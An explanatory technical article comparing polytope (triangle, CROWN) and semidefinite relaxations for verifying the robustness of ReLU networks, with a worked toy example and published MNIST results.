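# Ellipsoidal and semidefinite relaxations of neural network activations, compared with polytope relaxations

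## What does a neural network verifier relax?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The property is usually robustness. For example, a classifier that reads a road sign as a stop sign should still do so after any small change to the pixels. An exact proof takes too long for most networks of practical size, so verifiers replace the graph of each activation function (the nonlinear step inside a neuron) with a larger convex set, which is far easier to minimise over. A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Most verifiers use sets with flat sides. A smaller line of work uses sets with curved boundaries, either ellipsoids or the sets that semidefinite programs describe, in the hope that tighter proofs justify the extra computing time.

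### The worst-case margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

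The verifier also needs an input region around some reference input x₀. An ℓ∞ box lets each coordinate move by at most ε, separately from the others. An ℓ2 ball limits the total Euclidean length of the change to ε. If c is the correct class and f_i(x) is the score of class i, the quantity to compute is

m* = the minimum of f_c(x) − f_i(x) over all x in the region and all wrong classes i.

This is the worst-case margin, and the network is robust on the region exactly when m* is positive. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) builds its analysis on this problem. Verifiers usually solve it once for each wrong class.

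A toy example will serve for the rest of the section. Take two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that the margin against the only wrong class is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The sum of the two ReLUs is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust.

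Larger networks have no such shortcut. Every ReLU is either on or off, so N of them can form up to 2^N patterns, and no known method avoids something like this exponential growth in all cases. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a short proof that verification is NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true/false values that satisfy k clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three parts of a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum over all clauses therefore reaches k only when the puzzle has a solution. Fractional inputs could bring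 the sum to k even without a solution, so the network computes one more output per input, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. A fast way to decide whether the network can reach the output (k, 0, …, 0) would then solve the puzzle quickly.

Finding a bad input is thus NP-hard, and proving that none exists, which is the verifier's job, is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains an open set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. These are worst-case theorems, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Still, Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early exact verifier,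 can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

### Larger sets that are easier to search

A verifier replaces the set of values that the neurons can take with a larger set that contains it, and minimises the margin over the larger set. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxation is sound, meaning that the result is a certified lower bound on the true margin. If the bound is positive, the true margin is positive too. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the minimising point may be one that no real input produces. The relaxation gap is the difference between the bound and the true minimum margin.

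The methods differ in the shape of the larger set. A polytope is a set with flat faces, defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A linear program minimises a linear function over such a set, and if a minimum exists, at least one corner attains it. An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball, and a single quadratic inequality describes it.

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite (PSD) if v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function over PSD matrices that satisfy linear constraints. Its feasible set is a flat slice through the cone of PSD matrices, and it can have curved sides. For instance, the 2×2 matrix with rows (1 + x, y) and (y, 1 − x) is PSD exactly when x² + y² ≤ 1, which describes a disc. No finite list of linear inequalities can describe a disc. Every linear program is an SDP with a diagonal matrix, so SDPs can express everything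 that linear programs can and more. This does not guarantee that a particular SDP gives a better bound on a particular network.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the verifier already knows that the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU copies z. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Either way it acts as a straight line, and there is nothing to relax. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. Over the interval [l, u] the graph of such a neuron is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three points as corners. Writing y for the neuron's output, the two lower sides are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The upper side is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l):

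y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies in [−1, 3], the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.75. For an input interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the excess at zero is −lu/(u − l) and the triangle's area is −lu/2. Both shrink as the interval tightens. On [−1, 1], for example, the excess falls to 0.5. The tightness of the relaxation therefore depends on the pre-activation bounds as well as on the shape used.

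Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017). Using one triangle per unstable neuron and keeping the linear layers exact turns verification into a linear program. General-purpose solvers can handle it, but they are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs) (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Beta-CROWN*).

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation takes less computation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced its best-known version, CROWN. CROWN has three steps.

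1. Bound each neuron. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes as pushing a box through the network layer by layer. In the toy network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. CROWN gets tighter intervals by treating each hidden neuron as if it were an output and running the next two steps on it.
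2. Choose a line. Each unstable neuron gets one upper line, the top of its triangle, and one lower line y ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. A single line cannot follow both lower sides of the triangle, so this gives something away. On [−2, 2] the upper line is y ≤ z/2 + 1.
3. Substitute backwards. Starting from the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative, and repeats this through the layers until only the inputs remain.

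In the toy network, both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so we replace each with its upper line. This gives m(x) ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which simplifies to m(x) ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The lowest value of this bound over the box is −0.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5, so the method fails to prove that the margin is positive even though it is.

The last minimisation needs no solver, because the minimum of a linear function a·x + b over the region is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖. Here ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a for an ℓ∞ box, and the Euclidean length of a for an ℓ2 ball. The whole computation consists of matrix products. Zhang and colleagues report a certified bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

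Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for good ones. This method is called α-CROWN. *Fast and Complete* (Xu et al., 2020) used it inside a larger search that ran up to five times faster than earlier verifiers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a loop that computes an interval for each layer, builds the lines, substitutes backwards, evaluates the result over the region, then moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound and clips them to [0, 1]. Each round requires a full backward pass. The loop can't improve the bound on the toy network, because that bound uses only upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

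### Branch and bound

When a bound is negative, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. A ReLU known to be on or off is linear and needs no triangle. In the toy network, the verifier can first split on the sign of z₁. Where z₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, and the relaxed margin is at least 2.5 − (z₂/2 + 1), which never falls below 0.5. Where z₁ is non-negative, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits on the sign of z₂. With both ReLUs on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. With only the first one on, it is 2.5 − z₁. The margin is at least 0.5 in all three cases, which proves that it is always positive.

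This method is called branch and bound. It is complete, meaning that with enough time it always reaches a yes or a no, because nothing remains to relax once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verifiers can also split the input region, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one that handles tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a GPU. Completeness seems to require some form of splitting. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for any fixed convex relaxation with finite resources, and for any error threshold, some ReLU network makes the relaxation's error exceed that threshold. In branch and bound, a tighter relaxation leaves fewer cases to split, but each case takes more computation.

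### How researchers score verifiers

Researchers usually compare verifiers by verified accuracy, the attack upper bound and the time per input. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The attack upper bound is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a strong attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that lowers the margin, and projects it back whenever it leaves the region. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed one proves nothing, as Tang stresses. The true share of robust inputs therefore lies between the two figures, and the gap between them may be due to a weak verifier, a weak attack or both. The time per input is meaningless without the other two numbers. All three depend on the network and on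 ε, so comparisons reveal little about the relaxation unless they use the same network and region.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Speed within the limit earns no bonus. A relaxation that lifts a bound from −0.5 to −0.1 therefore gains nothing unless the rest of the search can settle the instance. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won first place in 2026.

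### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 there were many linear relaxations, and Salman and colleagues tested whether a better one could close the gap between verified bounds and attacks. Their framework covers every method that keeps the linear layers exact and relaxes each activation function separately over its own interval. The best such method uses the tightest convex set around each activation, which for a ReLU is the triangle, and computes every pre-activation bound by solving a linear program of the same kind. CROWN and its relatives are faster approximations to it. The paper also proves that dual methods, which bound the minimum from below by attaching multipliers to the constraints, cannot give a tighter bound than the best method in the framework.

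The group then computed this limit by solving one linear program for each bound on each neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The table converts some of their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into verified accuracy. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the input region is an ℓ∞ box. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

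| Training | ε | Attack upper bound | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast greedy relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

In the middle row, solving the relaxation to optimality verified about ten percentage points more images than the fast method, and the exact solver proved at least another 27 points robust. Because the exact solver proved these images robust, the failure to verify them comes from the relaxation and not from a weak attack. In the last row, almost no gap is left, because the network was trained to be easy to verify with a linear relaxation. How much the tightness of the relaxation matters depends heavily on how the network was trained.

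A companion experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify. On MNIST, PGD found attacks at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, and at less than 1.5 times for networks trained against the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. This evidence is weaker than the table because it uses only ten images per dataset and compares the certified radii only with attacks.

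The barrier assumes that the verifier relaxes one neuron at a time, and the toy network shows what this loses. At the input (1, 0) both ReLUs receive the value 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5, so the relaxed sum can reach 3, while the true sum never exceeds 2. For the first neuron, the point at height 1.5 is a mixture of three parts z₁ = 2 and one part z₁ = −2, and the only inputs that produce those values average to (0.5, 0.5). For the second neuron, the corresponding average is (0.5, −0.5). Each triangle is the best possible set for its own neuron, but no single mixture of inputs can bring both neurons to 1.5. A set that treated the pair jointly could include the valid inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which alone would raise the bound from −0.5 to the exact 0.5.

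Linear inequalities over several neurons can supply such information. So can a semidefinite program, whose matrix variable represents the products of pairs of neuron values. The theorem of Salman and colleagues covers neither method, but they warn that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron.

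## How does a semidefinite program represent a ReLU layer?

The triangle relaxation failed on the toy network because it treats each neuron separately. A semidefinite program has a variable for every product of two neuron values, and a single constraint on the whole matrix of products links these variables. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on. This version handles ReLU networks of any depth, whereas the same group's earlier semidefinite bound covered only one hidden layer.

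### A ReLU written with products

From here on, y is the value entering a ReLU and z is its output, so the two letters swap the roles they had in the triangle's formulas. The statement z = max(y, 0) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The condition z(z − y) = 0 leaves two candidates, z = 0 and z = y, and the conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y rule out the smaller one. If y = 2, the candidates are 0 and 2, and z ≥ y removes 0. If y = −2, the candidates are 0 and −2, and z ≥ 0 removes −2. The three conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Some papers, such as *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), write z(z − y) ≤ 0 instead, which is equivalent because z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y already make the product non-negative.

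Bounds on a value can take the same form. The number y lies between l and u exactly when (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to

y² ≤ (l + u)y − lu.

An ℓ∞ box gives one such inequality per input coordinate, while an ℓ2 ball gives a single inequality on the sum of the squared changes. The verifier then optimises a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints. This problem is exactly as hard as the original, but all of the difficulty now comes from the products in the quadratic constraints.

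### Lifting

Lifting replaces each product with its own variable. For a network with one hidden layer, let v be the vector containing the number 1, the inputs x and the hidden outputs z, and let M = vvᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of v. The first row of M contains the neuron values themselves, because the first entry of v is 1. The rest contains their squares and cross products. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of M. For example, if y is a weighted sum of inputs, then z² = yz sets the entry for z² equal to the same weighted sum of the entries for the products of z with each input.

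A matrix has the form vvᵀ, with v starting with 1, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is PSD, and it has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. Only the rank condition is not convex. For example, a single ReLU gives v = (1, 2, 2) at y = 2 and v = (1, −2, 0) at y = −2, and the average of the two matrices vvᵀ has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 2), which has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues drop only the rank condition, which leaves a semidefinite program. Every input still produces an allowed matrix, so the optimum over the larger set is a valid bound. The paper maximises the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and the negative of an upper bound on that difference is a certified lower bound on the margin.

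The entries of the averaged matrix above are averages over an even mixture of y = 2 and y = −2, with an average input of 0, an average output of 1 and an average squared input of 4. Any mixture of actual inputs gives an allowed matrix in this way. If the relaxation contained only mixtures, its bound would be exact, because the average of a linear objective over several inputs cannot exceed its largest value at any one of them. The relaxation gap comes from PSD matrices that satisfy all the constraints but match no mixture.

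For a deeper network, v lists the activations of every layer, and each ReLU adds the same constraints, with the previous layer in place of the input. The deepest network in the 2018 experiments had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The semidefinite program's matrix for this network has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries, whereas the linear program needs a few variables per neuron.

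### Positive and negative parts

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the 2018 program in an equivalent form. It splits the value y entering a ReLU into a positive part p = max(y, 0) and a negative part q = max(−y, 0), so that y = p − q. The ReLU outputs p, and its three conditions become p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0. For one neuron, the lifted matrix has rows (1, p, q), (p, P, 0) and (q, 0, Q), where P and Q stand for p² and q², and the zeros express pq = 0. The two forms are equivalent because p = z and q = z − y define a linear change of variables, which keeps a PSD matrix PSD.

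*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the split form with one small matrix per neuron. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third form, which writes the output as (y + |y|)/2 and relaxes the absolute value.

The split form also shows what the relaxation loses. For a real neuron, p and q are both non-negative, so pq = 0 forces one of them to be zero. Any PSD matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and the zero entry only requires the products pq to sum to zero across the pieces, so one piece can have a positive product and another a negative one. Brown and colleagues attribute the relaxation gap to constraints that hold for the sum but need not hold for each piece.

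### The set for one neuron

For a single ReLU with l ≤ y ≤ u, let Y stand for y² and Z for z². Because z² = yz, the entry for yz is also Z, and the lifted matrix has rows (1, y, z), (y, Y, Z) and (z, Z, Z). Putting v = (t, 1, −2) into the PSD condition v·Mv ≥ 0 cancels the terms in Z and leaves

t² + 2t(y − 2z) + Y ≥ 0.

This must hold for every t, and t = 2z − y gives (2z − y)² ≤ Y. The bounds on y give Y ≤ (l + u)y − lu. Together they imply

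z ≤ (y + √((l + u)y − lu))/2.

This is the upper edge of the set, an arc of a parabola. The lower edges are z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. At y = l the square root equals −l, so z = 0, and at y = u it equals u, so z = u. The arc therefore has the same end points as the triangle's upper side. Since the square root of a linear function is concave, the arc lies on or above the straight line between them, and the semidefinite set contains the triangle. For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle, as Raghunathan and colleagues also note.

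On the interval [−1, 3], at y = 0, the curve gives an upper bound of √3/2 ≈ 0.866 on the output, and the triangle gives 0.75. When l = −u, the term (l + u)y vanishes, the curve becomes the line z = (y + u)/2, and the two sets coincide. The difference grows as the interval becomes less symmetric about zero. At y = 0, the curve's bound is (u − l)/(2√(−lu)) times the triangle's. On [−0.1, 10], the bounds are 0.5 and 0.099.

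The semidefinite set is loose even where the ReLU is linear. If y lies in [1, 3], the output equals y, but at y = 2 the set allows outputs up to 2.118. Verifiers can avoid this looseness by replacing stable neurons with their linear formulas beforehand or by adding the triangle's upper side as a constraint.

### Vectors in place of numbers

A PSD matrix is a table of dot products, so each row of M corresponds to a vector. The unit vector **e** represents the constant 1, and the vectors **y** and **z** represent the neuron's input and output. The number y is the component of **y** along **e**, and Y is the squared length of **y**. When M has rank one, all the vectors lie on one line. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) describes the relaxation as letting them point in other directions.

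The condition z² = yz means that **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **y**, so by Thales's theorem **z** lies on a sphere that has **y** as a diameter. The sphere's centre is at height y/2 along **e** and its radius is half the length of **y**, so its highest point is at (y + √Y)/2, which is the formula above. The conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y cut off the lower part of the sphere. Every height between that cut and the highest point occurs on the sphere, so the one-neuron set has no other edges.

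For a fixed value of y, a longer vector **y** gives a larger sphere and lets the relaxation overstate the output by more. If **y** points in the same direction as **e** or the opposite direction, the largest allowed output is exactly max(y, 0). The tightness of the bound therefore depends on the constraints that limit the vectors' lengths. For a single neuron, the only such constraint is its interval. In a layer, all the vectors **y** are weighted sums of the same input vectors, so they cannot all be long at once.

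### Two neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues show the effect of this by maximising z₁ + z₂ for two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−ε, ε]. With ε = 1, this is the earlier toy network, whose margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. The same calculation as before gives a true maximum of 2ε and a linear-program value of 3ε.

The semidefinite bound takes three steps to derive. Y₁ and Y₂ denote the entries that represent (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and X₁ and X₂ denote the entries that represent x₁² and x₂².

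1. The one-neuron argument applies to each ReLU and gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (√Y₁ + √Y₂)/2.
2. Expanding the squares gives Y₁ + Y₂ = 2X₁ + 2X₂, because the entry for x₁x₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The box limits X₁ and X₂ to ε² each, so Y₁ + Y₂ ≤ 4ε².
3. Under this limit, √Y₁ + √Y₂ is largest when Y₁ = Y₂ = 2ε², where it equals 2√2·ε.

Since x₁ ≤ ε, the sum is at most (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε. The program reaches this value with x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, X₂ = ε² and both outputs equal to about 1.21ε.

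Step 2 introduces the coupling. The triangles in effect let Y₁ and Y₂ both equal 4ε². In the semidefinite program, Y₁ = 4ε² forces the vectors of x₁ and x₂ to coincide, so their difference is zero and Y₂ = 0. For the toy network, the certified bound is 2.5 − 2.414 ≈ 0.086. Because this bound is positive, the semidefinite program proves the network robust without splitting any neuron, whereas the linear bound of −0.5 was inconclusive.

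Raghunathan and colleagues also plot the allowed outputs at a fixed input, x₁ = x₂ = ε/2. With ε = 1, the true outputs are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The triangles allow the rectangle with z₁ between 1 and 1.5 and z₂ between 0 and 1, since neither neuron's limits depend on the other's output. The semidefinite set is the part of the disc (z₁ − ½)² + z₂² ≤ 1 with z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≥ 0, so z₁ can reach 1.5 only if z₂ is zero.

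The remaining excess over the true maximum, about 0.41ε, comes from errors that cancel when averaged. With ε = 1, the optimal matrix is an even mixture of two pieces, one at the input (1, 1) and one at (1, −1). At (1, 1), a real network outputs (2, 0), but the piece has outputs (1.707, 0.707). At (1, −1), both pairs are reversed. For the first neuron, z(z − y) equals −0.5 in one piece and +0.5 in the other, so the average is zero and the matrix is feasible. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) redraw the example for a program that also requires every entry of the split-form matrix to be non-negative, and get a strictly smaller set.

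The shape of the input region also matters. If the inputs lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around zero, the true maximum is still 2ε. Each neuron's input now lies in [−√2·ε, √2·ε], and the triangle relaxations give a bound of (1 + √2)ε. The ball's single constraint is X₁ + X₂ ≤ ε², so Y₁ + Y₂ ≤ 2ε², and the semidefinite bound is exactly 2ε. The ball limits the sum of X₁ and X₂, so they cannot both be as large as they could be in a box, which bounds each one separately.

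### Random weights

The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program can grow with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons. Each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, each input lies in [−1, 1], and the objective is the sum of all the outputs. The linear program's value is always at least md/2. The semidefinite program's value is at most γ(m√d + d√m) with probability at least 1 − exp(−(m + d)), where γ is a constant independent of m and d. If m and d both equal n, the linear program's value grows like n² and the semidefinite program's like n^1.5.

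For the linear half of the proof, every neuron's input ranges over [−d, d], so at x = 0 its triangle allows an output of d/2, and m such outputs add up to md/2. For the semidefinite half, let T be the sum of the entries for z² over all the neurons, and let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the outputs is at most √m·√T.
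2. The ReLU constraint replaces each z² by a weighted sum of products of z with the inputs. Because M is PSD, the total is at most ‖W‖·√S·√T, where S is the sum of the entries for the squared inputs.
3. The box gives S ≤ d. So T ≤ ‖W‖·√d·√T, which means √T ≤ ‖W‖·√d.

The sum of the outputs is therefore at most √(md)·‖W‖. For a random matrix of plus and minus ones, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times (√m + √d) with very high probability, which proves the theorem.

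In this setting, the semidefinite bound grows at the same rate as the true maximum. At a random corner of the box, each neuron's input is a sum of d random signs, typically about 0.8√d in size. About half of the neurons are on, so the outputs add up to about 0.4m√d. At the corner where each coordinate has the sign of its column's total weight, the outputs add up to at least about 0.8d√m. The linear program therefore overestimates the maximum by a factor that grows with the network.

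We can conclude little about trained networks from the theorem, for three reasons. First, it requires the rows of W to be nearly independent. If all m neurons had the same weights, ‖W‖ would be √(md), the bound would be md, and the linear program would already be exact. Trained weights can fall anywhere between these cases. Second, the input region is a box centred at zero, which makes every neuron's interval symmetric, the only case in which the curved set for a single neuron is as tight as the triangle. Third, the theorem covers only one hidden layer and leaves γ unspecified.

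A bound of the right order can still be far from exact. Brown and colleagues tested 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and the 2018 program was exact on none of them. *(DNN)²* reports experiments in which its bounds loosen as random networks become wider or deeper.

Dathathri and colleagues solved the semidefinite relaxation with a method that scales to convolutional networks. On an MNIST network trained on PGD attacks, with ε = 0.1, verified accuracy rose from 1% with a linear relaxation to 88%. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and training, with ε = 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%.

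### The MNIST results of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 random test images each, with an ℓ∞ box of ε = 0.1. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these came from work on an earlier certificate and was trained to keep a bound on its gradient small. Wong and Kolter had trained the other against a linear relaxation. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on PGD attacks. None had been trained with the new relaxation. The table gives the share of images that each method left uncertified, which is 100% minus the verified accuracy. The top row gives the share on which the PGD attack succeeded or the network was already wrong, and no certificate can leave a smaller share uncertified.

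| Method | Trained on a gradient bound | Trained against a linear relaxation | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The semidefinite program is the only method that gives useful results on all three networks. The linear program and the gradient bound each do well only on the network trained for them. Even there, the semidefinite program leaves fewer images uncertified, with 20% against 22% for the linear program and 20% against 35% for the gradient bound. On the first network, it also certified more images than an exact solver of the time, which left 30% uncertified.

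The first column gives the cleanest comparison of the two relaxations because, with only one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation bounds, so the drop from 97% to 20% comes from the relaxation alone. For a typical input, 75% of that network's hidden neurons switch between on and off within the box, compared with 20% in the network trained against the linear relaxation. The linear program replaces each switching neuron's ReLU with a triangle, so more switching leaves more room for error.

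The linear program's 100% in the third column makes it look weaker than it is. To keep the comparison fair, both methods used the same interval-arithmetic bounds for the three hidden layers, and these bounds are loose at that depth. Linear methods can compute better ones. On a smaller network with PGD training and the same ε, Salman and colleagues verified 38.4% of the images with the best single-neuron relaxation. The comparison suggests that the semidefinite program tolerates poor bounds far better than the linear program does.

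Some of the remaining gap between the semidefinite program and the PGD attack may come from a weak attack rather than a loose relaxation. After the attack, the average margin was 1.2 on the images the semidefinite program could not certify and 4.5 on those it could. Many of the uncertified images were thus close to misclassification, and a stronger attack might have succeeded on them.

On a four-core processor, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5. The experiments used only fully connected networks because general-purpose solvers could not handle the much larger matrices of convolutional ones.

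### Why the program needs bounds on every layer

The semidefinite program is well defined with bounds on the input alone, because the ReLU constraints never let **z** be longer than **y**. Bounds on the hidden layers are optional, whereas the linear program needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every triangle. However, when Raghunathan and colleagues removed the constraints that use the hidden-layer bounds, the semidefinite program failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

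A network with two neurons in sequence shows the reason. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let z = ReLU(x), and let the final output be ReLU(0.5 − z). The true maximum is 0.5, which occurs when z = 0. Write S for the entry that represents z². The second ReLU receives 0.5 − z, and the square of this value has the entry 0.25 − z + S. By the one-neuron argument, the output is at most

(0.5 − z + √(0.25 − z + S))/2.

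Without a bound on z, the program allows z = 0 and S = 1, and the bound is 0.81. These values describe a neuron whose average output is zero and whose average squared output is one, which is impossible for a value that is never negative. If the verifier adds 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 through the quadratic constraint S ≤ z, the square root is at most 0.5 and the bound becomes exactly 0.5.

In the vector picture, a hidden neuron's output vector can be long and point away from **e**, and the next layer's weights can stretch it further. Layer bounds keep these vectors short. Any valid bounds can be used, and interval arithmetic was enough for useful certificates in the 2018 experiments. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe tight intermediate bounds as critical in deep networks, but note that the semidefinite program itself is too slow to compute them because each neuron would need its own run. In practice,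 they come from a faster method such as bound propagation.

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) dispute the value of these constraints in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. Standard solvers need the constraints to allow at least one matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, and layer bounds can rule out every such matrix. For example, if a neuron's upper bound is zero, the diagonal entry for its square must also be zero, so the matrix cannot have only positive eigenvalues. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, the 2018 program solved 98% of the problems at 8 layers, 14% at 10 and none at 12. Without the hidden-layer bounds, the solver solved every problem up to 12 layers and 66% at 16 layers, and the certified bounds were only slightly worse.

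The two experiments measured different things. Ueda and colleagues first used bounds from α-CROWN to delete neurons that are always off, then averaged the loss over problems that every method could solve, which excludes the deepest networks. Raghunathan and colleagues counted certified images on much wider networks. The two-neuron chain proves that dropping the bounds can loosen a certificate, so doing so is safe only after checking the loss on the network in question.

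## What makes a semidefinite bound exact?

The semidefinite program certified a margin of 0.086 on the toy network, whose true margin is 0.5. The bound would be exact if the program's optimal matrix were a mixture of matrices produced by actual inputs. Some researchers look for conditions under which the bound is already exact, and others add constraints until it is.

### When the optimal matrix has rank one

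Zhang asks how far an input must move from a reference point before the network's output comes within a distance ρ of a chosen target. All distances are Euclidean. If the target moves away while ρ grows, the ball around it approaches a half-space, so the distance to the nearest misclassified input is a limiting case. The semidefinite relaxation of this problem gives a lower bound on the distance, and the bound is exact when the optimal matrix is unique and has rank one.

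For a single ReLU, let y₀ be the reference input and t the target output. In the vector picture, **z** lies in the ball that has **y** as a diameter, and it must also lie within ρ of the point t**e**. Such a **z** exists when the distance from t**e** to the ball's centre exceeds its radius by at most ρ. Doubling this inequality gives

‖**y** − 2t**e**‖ − ‖**y**‖ ≤ 2ρ.

The boundary of this region is one sheet of a hyperboloid, a surface on which the distances to two fixed points differ by a constant. The tip of the sheet lies on the axis along **e** at height t − ρ, and the sheet opens downwards around the reference point y₀**e**. The semidefinite program returns the distance from y₀**e** to the nearest point on the sheet. This distance is exact if the nearest point is the tip, and too small if it is anywhere else on the sheet.

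When t = 1 and y₀ = −1, the input must rise to 1 − ρ, so the true distance is 2 − ρ. At ρ = 0.4, the tip is the nearest point, and the program returns the exact distance, 1.6. At ρ = 0.8, the sheet is narrower, so a sideways step leaves it sooner than an upward step, and the program returns 1.04 instead of 1.2. Zhang proves that, for a positive target, the relaxation fails only when y₀ is negative and ρ lies between t²/(t − y₀) and t. In this example, the failures start at ρ = 0.5.

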